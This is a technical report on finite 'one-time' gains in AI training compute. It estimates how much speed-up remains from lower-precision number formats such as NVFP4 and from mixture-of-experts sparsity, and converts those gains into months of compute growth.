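# Unused One-Time Gains in AI Capability: Their Size, Their Timing and the Case for Early or Late Use

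## What a one-time gain is and how to measure one

In AI development, a one-time gain is an improvement with a limit. Once developers have fully used it, it stops adding to the rate of progress. For example, a chip that calculates with 16-bit numbers can get faster by switching to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, but the number of bits cannot fall to zero. Similarly, a company can move idle chips into training only until none are idle. Computation per dollar, by contrast, is a trend with no such limit in view. It has risen for decades and may keep rising. A one-time gain raises capability permanently but speeds up growth only while it is being used. The stored gain is the part that developers have not yet used.

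### The units

Developers train a language model by feeding it text split into tokens, each a word or a fragment of one, and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and the work is usually counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token, and inference about two.

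In the 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov estimates that OpenAI used about 24,000 chips in 2022 to pretrain GPT-4 (pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training). Each chip could do 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Running at 40% of that speed for three and a half months, the chips would do somewhat more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Because such totals are so large, people count them in orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten and two are a factor of a hundred.

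A raw FLOP count omits the gains from better methods, which get more from the same computation. Effective compute includes these gains by multiplying raw computation by a compute multiplier, the number of times more computation the old method would need to match the new one. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used this idea early, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They reported that the computation in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012 and that methods had become about 25 times as efficient, so effective compute had grown about 7.5 million-fold.

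That multiplication depends on choices that are not visible in the final number. Effective compute is a relative measure, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, so someone has to choose both the test on which the old and new methods count as equal and the scale at which to compare them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier as a function f(C). If the old method needs computation C, the new one needs C/f(C) for the same performance. The paper measures the multiplier for the change from LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. It was 7.9x at a modest level of performance and 29x at a stricter level, and extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77x.

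The measured gain depends just as much on the baseline. When larger and larger Transformers are compared with an LSTM, the multiplier grows with each model and progress looks exponential, but the same models show hardly any progress over an early Transformer, which improves with scale at nearly the same rate. The experiments used very small models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, objects that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP while the conclusions extend to 10²³. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, also criticizes effective compute because a new method may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than it extends what the best models can do, and the measure does not separate the two effects.

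### From hardware overhang to one-time gains

A related, older idea is hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg applied this kind of reasoning in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They argued that if a runaway AI transition happens, an early one is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one, because the longer the software takes, the more cheap hardware there is to run it on.

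In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, one participant remarked that overhangs of hardware and content were "one-off events" and had probably been used up already. The remark was premature for hardware. Andy Jones's 2020 essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* compared the roughly $5 million of computation in GPT-3 with the $100 billion or so that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent each year on research and capital projects. It argued that existing technology budgets could support models 100 to 1,000 times larger, and that the first hundredfold increase could come within months. The companies had the money, but growth was slower than the essay suggested. GPT-4, which used about 60 times GPT-3's computation, came out in 2023, more than two and a half years later.

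By 2023 the word "overhang" had so many meanings that Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, advised people to define it or avoid it. Stein-Perlman thought the best definition was the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. To compare different kinds of gain, this report uses a somewhat wider definition, the amount by which developers could quickly raise capability if they chose to and had permission. This includes a stored gain that needs only a change of software, but not one that needs a new chip factory.

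The argument about dates comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner expects effective compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and by more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, gave only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade at its best. Much of the difference, on this account, comes from "one-time gains" that run out around 2030:

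- Spending on the largest projects goes from about a million dollars to $100 billion or even $1 trillion. Beyond that, companies and whole economies run short of money, and spending can grow only about as fast as GDP, at some 2% a year.
- Chips become specialised for AI. Developers have moved from general processors to graphics processors (GPUs), then to chips adapted to Transformers, and from the 64- and 32-bit numbers of traditional supercomputing (fp64 and fp32) to 8-bit ones (fp8). Once chips are fully specialised, little improvement beyond Moore's law remains.
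- Research on algorithms grows until most of the suitable people already work on AI.

Aschenbrenner concludes that artificial general intelligence might be a long way off if it does not arrive during this burst. Of the gains listed, spending and specialisation have ceilings, but Aschenbrenner expects algorithmic progress to slow without reaching a hard limit, so it is not a one-time gain in the strict sense. Precision could also drop below 8 bits, since the newest chips already offered 4-bit arithmetic.

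### Five questions to ask of a gain

Knowing that a gain is finite does not settle how much it matters. That depends on the answers to five further questions.

- What is the ceiling? The answer has to be a multiplier on a named baseline. If every halving of number width doubles a chip's speed, the move from 16 bits to 4 has a ceiling of 4x.
- How much have developers already used? Gains multiply, so logarithms give the fairest measure. A developer who trains in 8 bits has used 2x of that 4x and has 2x stored. The share used is ln 2 / ln 4, or half.
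- How discrete is it? Some gains arrive in one step and others over years, and a single change can also pay out slowly. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency and attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both are worth more at larger scale, so developers drew more from them each year as training runs grew, and the total looks like a smooth trend.
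- What is the lead time, from the decision to use the gain to its effect on a working model? New software can go into the next training run. A new chip takes something like 18 months to design before anyone manufactures it. Slowdowns have a delay too: one commenter on Nesov's essay expects that a sharp slowdown in computation by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.
- Can outsiders see it? They can photograph a data centre and read a chip's specifications. They mostly cannot tell which number format a closed laboratory trains in. Nesov puts the leading models of 2024 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if their developers used 16-bit numbers and about twice that if they used 8-bit ones.

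### Converting a gain into months

A multiplier is hard to judge by itself, and time is easier. If computation grows r-fold a year, it grows rᵗ-fold in t years. A gain of g is therefore worth the t for which rᵗ = g, which in months is

12 · ln(g) / ln(r)

The reference points are two growth rates for training computation from Nesov, 3.55x a year while spending rises fast and 1.4x a year once spending levels off. Computation doubles in 12 × 0.693 / 1.267 = 6.6 months at the first rate and in 12 × 0.693 / 0.336 months, or about two years, at the second.

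| Gain | Worth at 3.55x a year | Worth at 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 4 months | 14 months |
| 2x | 6.6 months | 25 months |
| 4x | 13 months | 49 months |
| 10x | 22 months | 82 months |

The same gain stands out far more when other growth is slow. Suppose developers spread a doubling evenly over two years. Growth of 3.55x a year rises to about 5x, which an observer might take for two good years. Growth of 1.4x a year rises to almost 2x, which is twice the normal speed on a logarithmic scale. After the doubling, growth returns to its old rate.

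Separate gains can be multiplied together, and the months of growth each is worth added up, only if the gains do not interfere with one another, and they often do. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements they had first tested one at a time, the total gain was 7.9x, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7x. At a growth rate of 3.55x a year, that is 20 months of growth instead of 29.

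It is also easy to compare the wrong quantities. Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude in four years refer to effective compute and equal nearly 18x a year. At that rate, a doubling is worth less than three months. But nobody knows such rates well. Epoch AI's best guess for progress in software alone is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Raw computation is a steadier yardstick, but it makes every gain appear to be worth more time than it would if measured against all progress together.

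### Trends made of one-time gains

Nesov doubts that one-time gains in hardware can be distinguished from the trend at all. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, a commenter proposed counting the expected fall in chip makers' profit margins as a one-time gain. Nesov calculated that the avoidable margin is at most about 60% of a training system's cost, equivalent to 2.8 years of growth at 1.4x a year. But Nesov objected that Moore's law probably consists largely of such factors, and that people label as "one-time" the ones they happen to know about.

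The history of NVIDIA's chips supports this. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a set of slides by the company's chief scientist, shows single-chip inference speed rising 5,000-fold in twelve years, or about 2x a year. Dally attributes the increase to number formats (32x), complex instructions (12.5x), better manufacturing processes (3x), sparsity, which means skipping some of the zeros (2x), and larger chips (2x). Most of these have visible limits. Complex instructions help because each one starts many arithmetic operations, which spreads out the energy used to fetch it. That overhead has fallen from 2,000% of the energy used for the arithmetic to 16%, so removing the rest would save very little.

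The commenter proposed measuring the trend with precision and sparsity held constant, which gives about 1.35x a year per unit of chip area, and counting the one-time gains separately. Dally's figures give a similar rate once number formats, sparsity and chip size are removed, leaving a factor of 39 over twelve years, or 1.36x a year. Yet most of that remainder is the 12.5x from complex instructions, which is itself a one-time gain and nearly exhausted, so the "constant" trend still includes a one-time gain. Manufacturing alone contributes 1.1x a year. The commenter gives denser transistors most of the credit, perhaps because they made room for the circuits that the new instructions use, but the trend includes the one-time gain however the credit is divided.

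A list of one-time gains is a bad way to forecast total progress. Adding known gains to a historical trend risks counting them twice, since the trend already includes earlier gains like them. Subtracting the exhausted ones assumes that nobody will find replacements, and even a familiar source can have more left than it seems. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an earlier account of the same progress, put the gain from number formats at 16x, half of Dally's later figure. The list can still show how much remains in each known source, whether it could arrive suddenly, and how much a trend will need from elsewhere. For example, shortening 4-bit numbers won't give another 32x, so a trend that needs a gain of that size will have to get it from other sources.

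### Why the FLOP is a poor common unit

These counts are all in FLOP, which is becoming a poor unit for comparing different chips because its definition doesn't specify how many bits the numbers have. Nesov puts NVIDIA's B200 at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Dally's figure for the same chip is eight times as high, 20 × 10¹⁵, because he uses 4-bit numbers and includes the doubling from sparsity.

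United States export rules correct for number width by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the width keeps the same score. This overcorrects for the purpose of judging one-time gains. If a model trains as well in 8 bits as in 16, its developer gains a factor of two in speed, but the score does not change.

Programs also seldom come close to a chip's peak speed. Well-tuned programs reach 35% to 50% of it and poorly tuned ones 10% to 20%; Meta reported 38% to 43% for the training of its largest Llama 3.1 model. Better software can therefore double a data centre's useful output without changing its rated FLOP. As chip designs diverge, so do the operations they are built around. FuriosaAI, a chip company, builds its processor around tensor contractions, which do more calculation for each piece of data than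 the matrix multiplications of a GPU. Groq and Cerebras put memory directly on the chip, and much of their advantage comes from getting data to the arithmetic units quickly, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. A fairer comparison would measure the time and money needed to train the same model to the same quality on each chip.

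## Lower-precision number formats

AI developers have been shortening the numbers inside their models for years, from 32 bits to 16, then 8 and now 4. Shorter numbers use less memory and energy, and a chip can multiply more of them per second, but they are less exact. How much of this gain remains depends on how much rounding a model can tolerate during training and on which formats chip makers build into their hardware.

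### How a few bits hold a number

Computers store fractional numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold an exponent and the rest hold a fraction. Extra exponent bits widen the range between very small and very large numbers, as Hu, Luschi and Balanca explain in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), and extra fraction bits put more points inside that range. Here is what happens to π in four common formats:

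| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest number | π becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1415927 |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 1 + 4 + 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1 version) | 1 + 2 + 1 | 6 | 3 |

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Many numbers in a neural network are far smaller than 0.5 and would round to zero. Block scaling avoids this by dividing the numbers into short blocks and storing one shared multiplier, called the scale, with each block. Multiplying the eight magnitudes by the scale fits them to the range of numbers in that block.

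Two such formats are in use. MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers, each with a scale that must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, each with an 8-bit scale that can take values between the powers of two, and adds one more scale for the whole table of numbers. NVIDIA's technical report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) illustrates the difference with a block whose largest number is slightly above 3. The best scale is slightly above 0.5, which places that number at 6, the top of the FP4 range. MXFP4 has to round the scale up to 1, so the largest number becomes 3 and the values 4 and 6 go unused. NVFP4 can use a scale much closer to the best one. It uses 4.5 bits per number, including each number's share of its block's scale, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

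Halving the width of a number roughly halves the memory it needs and the energy used to move it. Multiplier circuits shrink even more, because their size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits they handle, so a chip can more than double its speed when the width halves. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* lists the GB300, a version of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in BF16, 5 × 10¹⁵ in FP8 and 15 × 10¹⁵ in NVFP4. For Rubin, the next generation, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* gives 4 × 10¹⁵, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ and 35 × 10¹⁵. These ratios partly reflect what the designers chose to put on the chip. From GB300 to Rubin, NVIDIA raised FP8 speed 3.5-fold but BF16 speed only 1.6-fold.

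### From 16 bits to 4

BF16 was the usual training format before FP8, which was also in wide use by 2025. Blackwell was NVIDIA's first chip generation with built-in arithmetic for 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4). Earlier chips could store weights in FP4 but had to convert them to a wider format before multiplying, so FP4 saved memory but not computation.

Running a finished model in 4 bits came first because it is easier. The weights no longer change, so developers can choose the scales once and check the result. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored close to its FP8 results when converted to NVFP4. Its score fell from 85 to 84 on a knowledge test and from 81 to 80 on a science test, and rose from 89 to 91 on a mathematics contest.

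Developers have since begun to prepare models for 4-bit weights by rounding the weights during training, so that the model learns to compensate for the errors. OpenAI did this in MXFP4 for over 90% of the parameters of its open GPT-OSS models. The 120-billion-parameter version fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, whereas its weights would take up about 240 GB in BF16. Smaller weights also speed up output, since a chip has to read them from memory repeatedly as it generates text. Most of the gain in inference is therefore already available to anyone with recent chips.

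### Training in 4 bits

Training is harder because the numbers change at every step and small errors can build up. At each step, every layer performs three large matrix multiplications, each about a third of the work. The first, the forward pass, computes the layer's output. The second carries the error signal, called the gradient, back to the previous layer. The third uses the gradient to calculate how the layer's weights should change.

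For the 2025 report, NVIDIA's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and an equivalent model in FP8 for comparison. Their method had four parts, and the 12B model trained worse when they removed any one of them:

- They left 16% of the linear layers (the layers that consist of matrix multiplication) in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. With every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the model's errors grew instead of shrinking.
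- They spread out extreme values with a Hadamard transform, a rotation that mixes 16 numbers together. For example, a block that holds 16 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen numbers of size 4, which FP4 stores exactly. Rotating both sides of a multiplication leaves its result unchanged.
- They rounded gradients at random. A gradient of 3.2 becomes 3 with a probability of 80% and 4 with a probability of 20%, so the average is right. Ordinary rounding always gives 3, and that bias can accumulate over many steps.
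- They scaled weights in square blocks of 16 by 16. The backward multiplications read the weight table sideways, and with row-shaped blocks the same weight would round to one value going forward and another going back.

The NVFP4 model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Most test scores were nearly the same, such as 62.58% against FP8's 62.62% on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, but the NVFP4 model's coding average was about three points lower. Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the loss gap. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with just 6% of the run's computation in higher precision.

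*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) compared several such methods on two models, each trained on up to a trillion tokens. One was a dense 8B model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and the other was a 30B mixture of experts, which uses about 3B for each token. The best combination, called Mosaic, finished less than 1.2% behind BF16 on the dense model and less than 0.81% behind on the mixture of experts. It improved on NVIDIA's 2025 method by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points respectively, well above the differences of 0.03 to 0.06% between repeated runs, but test scores did not improve consistently.

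All those runs kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8B model in NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with Mosaic. So a short test can't show that a method will keep working in a longer run, though it can rule out a bad one. The ranking of the methods also didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better early on.

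This makes it hard to judge the attempts to do without BF16 layers. Hu and colleagues noticed that NVFP4's block scale wastes a bit on the sign, since a scale is never negative. They gave that bit to the exponent, which raised the largest scale from 448 to 61,440, and then trained an 8B model with FP4 in all 112 eligible layers and no Hadamard transform. Its final loss was lower than with NVIDIA's method. But their chips didn't support the format, so they emulated it in software, and they stopped at 189 billion tokens, before the point where the other 8B model had failed.

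*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) provides stronger evidence on training length. Its developers trained a 4B model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers. But the model is half the size and has a normalised design that may produce fewer extreme values. The BF16 layers are therefore probably not a fundamental requirement, but nobody has shown that a large model can do without them.

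Findings differ even on which techniques help. Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, trained an 8B model on AMD chips. Using MXFP4 throughout took 26–27% more tokens than FP8 to reach the same quality, and most of the degradation came from the multiplication that computes weight changes. A fixed Hadamard transform cut the extra tokens to 8–9%. Randomised transforms and random rounding, both part of NVIDIA's method, stopped the model from reaching the target. MXFP4's coarser scales may be the reason, but a developer would still need to test either recipe on a new model before relying on it.

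### The largest models trained this way

The largest documented model with most of its training arithmetic in 4 bits is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion of them for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about nine times as much as the 12B run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an intermediate model with 120 billion parameters. The increase from 12 billion to 550 billion parameters took about nine months.

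The developers estimated the effect of 4-bit training without training a full BF16 copy for comparison. They branched off the run at three points, continued each branch in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and measured how much the loss improved. The average improvement was below 0.4%. This probably understates the harm from 4-bit training, because a short BF16 stretch cannot undo all the effects of the earlier training. The run also became unstable at one point, but switching to BF16 didn't fix that, so the number format was probably not the cause.

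Two other models have more total parameters but used 4-bit formats for less of their training. DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Huang and colleagues describe its expert weights as trained for FP4, with most other components in FP8. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Its training used NVFP4 for the forward pass of the expert layers and FP8 for the backward multiplications.

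The public evidence does not show which number formats the leading closed laboratories use. Nemotron 3 Ultra used only about 0.5% of the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Nesov estimates for the leading models of 2026, so the public evidence comes from training runs far smaller than those at the frontier. A frontier developer may have gone further, or may have judged the risk to an expensive run too high.

### How much faster is a 4-bit run?

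The layers left in BF16 limit the gain. Suppose that every layer costs the same and that matrix multiplication takes all the time. Let s₈ and s₄ be the speeds of FP8 and FP4 relative to BF16 on the same chip, and let s be the speed of the format used for the last 15% of layers. Compared with a run entirely in FP8, the speed-up is

(1/s₈) ÷ (0.85/s₄ + 0.15/s)

On the GB200, an earlier version of Blackwell, FP8 is twice as fast as BF16 and FP4 is four times as fast. If a BF16 run takes 1 unit of time, the FP8 run takes 0.5 and the mixed run takes 0.85/4 + 0.15 = 0.36, so the mixed run is about 1.4 times as fast as the FP8 run. The same calculation gives the speed-ups for the other cases.

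| Chip | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Last 15% in BF16 | Last 15% in FP8 | All in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2x | 4x | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2x |
| GB300 | 2x | 6x | 1.7x | 2.3x | 3x |
| Rubin | 4.4x | 8.8x | 0.92x | 1.7x | 2x |

On Rubin, the method that worked in 2025 is slightly slower than plain FP8. It keeps 15% of the layers in BF16, which is so much slower there than the other formats that those layers take about 60% of the time. The mixed run matches plain FP8's speed when BF16 handles 13% of the work. NVIDIA's researchers still saw stable training with only the last four blocks of the 12B model in BF16, or about 6.5% of its linear layers. That share would make the run about 1.3 times as fast as plain FP8 on Rubin. Moving those last layers to FP8 would make it faster still. The 2025 report recommends either BF16 or FP8 for them, although its own NVFP4 runs used BF16.

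Measured gains are much smaller than the table suggests. Thinking Machines Lab used NVFP4 only in the expert layers. Compared with using FP8 throughout, this made pretraining 8% faster and reinforcement learning, in which the model also has to generate large amounts of text, 20% faster. Speeding up only the forward pass by the GB300's full 3x would have made training 29% faster. Once the arithmetic was faster, communication between chips became a bottleneck. Cim and colleagues gained 20% per training step but needed 8–9% more tokens, so their overall gain was 9–10%.

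In *Dory1.0-4B*, the speed gain over BF16 was about 20%, even though FP4 multiplication is at least four times as fast on Blackwell. A gain of that size would be expected if only about a fifth of the running time got the full speedup. Rounding numbers to 4 bits and rotating them also take time. When Hu and colleagues removed both the Hadamard transforms and the BF16 layers from NVIDIA's method, the model processed 21% more tokens per second.

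The best published result is for a much larger model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* describes a benchmark run that pretrained it to a set target in 64.6 minutes on 512 GB300 chips, 1.9 times as fast as an earlier FP8 entry. Multiplication takes up a larger share of training time in large dense models, so they should gain more from lower precision. But some of the speedup may come from other improvements made between the two entries.

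A speed-up figure overstates the gain from a lower-precision format if it ignores the format's worse loss, because closing the gap takes more training. In NVIDIA's tests on an 8B model, MXFP4's loss finished about one percentage point further behind BF16's than NVFP4's did, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to catch up with NVFP4. At the same ratio of extra tokens to loss, closing Mosaic's gap of nearly 1.2% on a model of that size would take over 40% more tokens, enough to cancel a 1.4x speed-up. The ratio surely varies between models, and switching to BF16 late in training is a remedy that takes less compute.

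### Below 4 bits

A 3-bit number has eight possible values and a 2-bit number has four. Ternary models restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Multiplying by such a weight requires only adding, subtracting or skipping. In Microsoft's BitNet b1.58, the best-known example, the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) still use 8 bits, and training keeps a more precise copy of the weights to accumulate small updates. Ternary weights therefore save memory and energy in a finished model but do little to reduce the resources needed for training.

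Scaling laws for precision can be used to decide whether a narrower number format is worth using. According to Agrusa and colleagues, an earlier study, *Quartet*, models rounding errors in the forward pass as a loss of parameters and bias in the backward pass as a loss of training data. The format is worth using if its extra speed outweighs both losses.

If a future chip handled 2-bit numbers twice as fast as FP4, and the last 15% of layers stayed in FP8, training would run 1.6 times as fast as the equivalent 4-bit run. The 2-bit format would lose that advantage if it needed 60% more tokens. MXFP4 needs 36% more tokens than NVFP4 because of its coarser scales alone, though both have sixteen codes for each number. Dropping to four codes would very likely push the increase past 60%. If each block of 16 numbers still needed an 8-bit scale, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits per number, so it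 would reduce memory use by a factor of only 1.8 compared with NVFP4.

Nesov expects that training will probably not go below NVFP4, and this arithmetic supports his prediction. The prediction is weaker for storage. Huang and colleagues cite work that compresses a language model's record of earlier tokens to about 3 bits per number, and a video model's to 2 bits, with little loss of quality. This saves memory but doesn't make the arithmetic faster, because the chip has to expand the numbers before it can use them. Better formats could also make training practical at lower precision. Aschenbrenner's 2024 list of one-time gains stopped at 8 bits, and within about two years NVIDIA had trained a 550B model mostly in 4 bits.

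### What remains, and when it could arrive

For a developer who already trains in FP8, the hardware limits the speedup from switching to a lower-precision format to 2x on GB200 or Rubin and 3x on GB300. The speedup in controlled comparisons has so far been about 1.1x. Better software should raise that, and using FP8 in the last layers would allow up to 1.7x on most chips, before any deduction for a worse loss. A reasonable estimate of the unused gain is 1.1x to 2x, with 1.5x as a middle value. A 1.5x gain equals about four months of growth in computation at 3.55x a year, or 14 months at 1.4x a year. The estimate doesn't apply to developers who have already switched.

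On a logarithmic scale starting from BF16, a developer who trains in FP8 has already used 39% of the available gain on GB300, 50% on GB200 and 68% on Rubin.

Companies with Blackwell chips could get most of the remaining gain in their next training run, since it requires only new software and enough testing to trust it with a long run. Companies with older NVIDIA chips have to replace them first, and the gain will be hard to separate from the other advantages of new hardware. Rubin's published speeds include faster 4-bit arithmetic but no narrower floating-point format, so training below 4 bits at full hardware speed would have to wait for a later generation.

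Nesov estimates that training computation grew 12-fold every two years from 2022 to 2026, and that lower precision may have contributed another 2x over each two years. Together these make 24x every two years, or 4.9x a year. Once lower precision provides no further gains, the same growth in spending and the same chip improvements would yield about 3.5x a year.

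## Sparse models and sparse attention

Shorter numbers make each multiplication cheaper, whereas sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications altogether. AI developers use the word for three separate techniques:

- A mixture of experts is a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.
- 2:4 sparsity sets half of the weights in a table to zero, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them.
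- Sparse attention restricts the model to part of the earlier text when it processes each token.

Mixtures of experts matter most for pretraining, and sparse attention matters most for long texts. 2:4 sparsity has mattered little so far.

### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a Transformer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores all the experts. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A layer that runs 8 of its 64 experts has 8x sparsity.

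Training computation depends only on the active parameters, so the idle experts add capacity without adding computation. But they take up memory, and the chips have to send each token to wherever its experts are stored.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared models with between 0% and 98% of their experts inactive, trained on compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so they could train on more tokens with the same computation. When the total number of parameters was fixed, however, small models did worse if they were too sparse, and below about 500 million parameters a dense model was usually best.

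The largest of these runs used about a millionth of the computation used to train a leading model of 2026. The formula that Abnar and colleagues fitted to their results explained 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it, but only 68% among the 98%-sparse models they had held back as a test. Sparser models were also weaker at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss, possibly because they do less computation per token. Writing out more reasoning steps may make up for this.

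### From 8x to 30x

Abnar and colleagues don't give a compute multiplier, so Nesov read one off their charts. On that reading, the multiplier over a dense model is about 3x at 8x sparsity and about 6x at 30x sparsity. It grows roughly with the square root of the sparsity (√8 ≈ 2.8 and √30 ≈ 5.5). If that continued, doubling the multiplier again would take about 120x sparsity.

However, sparsity also raises the best number of training tokens per active parameter by the same factors, as Nesov noted in *Slowdown After 2028*. Meta had measured about 40 tokens per parameter for dense Llama 3 models, which implies about 120 at 8x sparsity (3 times as many) and 240 at 30x (6 times as many).

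Nesov expects training a leading model of 2028 to take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By the usual rule, training a model with N active parameters on r tokens per active parameter takes 6 × N × rN FLOP, so N = √(2 × 10²⁸ / (6r)). Nesov also assumes that developers have at most 200 trillion unique tokens.

| | 8x sparsity | 30x sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 240 |
| Active parameters | 5.3 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
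| Total parameters | 42 trillion | 112 trillion |
| Tokens wanted | 630 trillion | 900 trillion |
| Shortfall in unique data | 3.2x | 4.5x |

Nesov splits the 4.5x shortfall equally between a larger model and repeated data. The model has 2.1 times as many active parameters (7.9 trillion) and is trained on the data 2.1 times. At 30x sparsity, it has about 240 trillion parameters in total.

Computation grows 15-fold between Nesov's 2026 and 2028 models, and the extra 2x from sparsity would bring the total to 30x. Nesov guesses that the data shortage reduces this to perhaps 20x. Sparsity causes only part of that loss, because a run of this size would be 3.2x short of data even at 8x sparsity. Dividing the loss between that shortfall and the further shortfall from the extra sparsity, in proportion to their logarithms, leaves sparsity contributing about 1.8x. Attributing the whole loss to sparsity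 would leave 1.3x.

The figure of 200 trillion tokens is also a guess. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, two open models from 2025, had training sets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens. With 40 trillion tokens instead of 200 trillion, the shortfall at 30x sparsity would be 22x.

### What repeated data costs

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of dense models with up to a billion parameters. Each further pass over the same data did more damage than the one before, and the damage was greater for larger models. But beyond a certain point, a larger model was still a better use of computation than another pass. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed budget, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for 3 passes clearly beat a 700-million-parameter model trained for 10. This supports Nesov's choice of a larger model, but not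 necessarily the equal split.

Mixtures of experts tolerate less repetition of training data than dense models do. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with dense models that had the same number of active parameters. Small dense models could train on the same data 8 times with little harm. The mixtures of experts began to suffer at 4 passes, and by 32 passes they performed worse than the dense models. The harm from repetition depended on total parameters rather than active ones.

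Two passes look safe by that standard. But the largest model in the study had 8.5 billion parameters in total, and Nesov's 2028 model would have about 28,000 times as many, so the safe number of passes could be much lower. Jha and colleagues reduced the damage from repetition with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and strong masking kept the sparse models ahead of dense ones even after 64 passes. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that developers can safely repeat scarce data many more times if they mix it with plentiful generic data.

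### Does very high sparsity keep paying?

Nesov thinks any amount of extra sparsity would help if data were unlimited, since the charts show no levelling off. One commenter on these estimates called that result trivial, because with infinite data a developer could build a giant table of questions and answers, which takes almost no computation to use. The commenter argued that the same trick would improve any algorithm, so the result reveals little about real networks.

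Another commenter, who had disagreed with Nesov about sparsity, became more open to lower figures for the largest models because data is scarcest for them. But the commenter added that outsiders don't know how much data the leading laboratories have, and that it could be a lot if it includes images, video and code collected from users.

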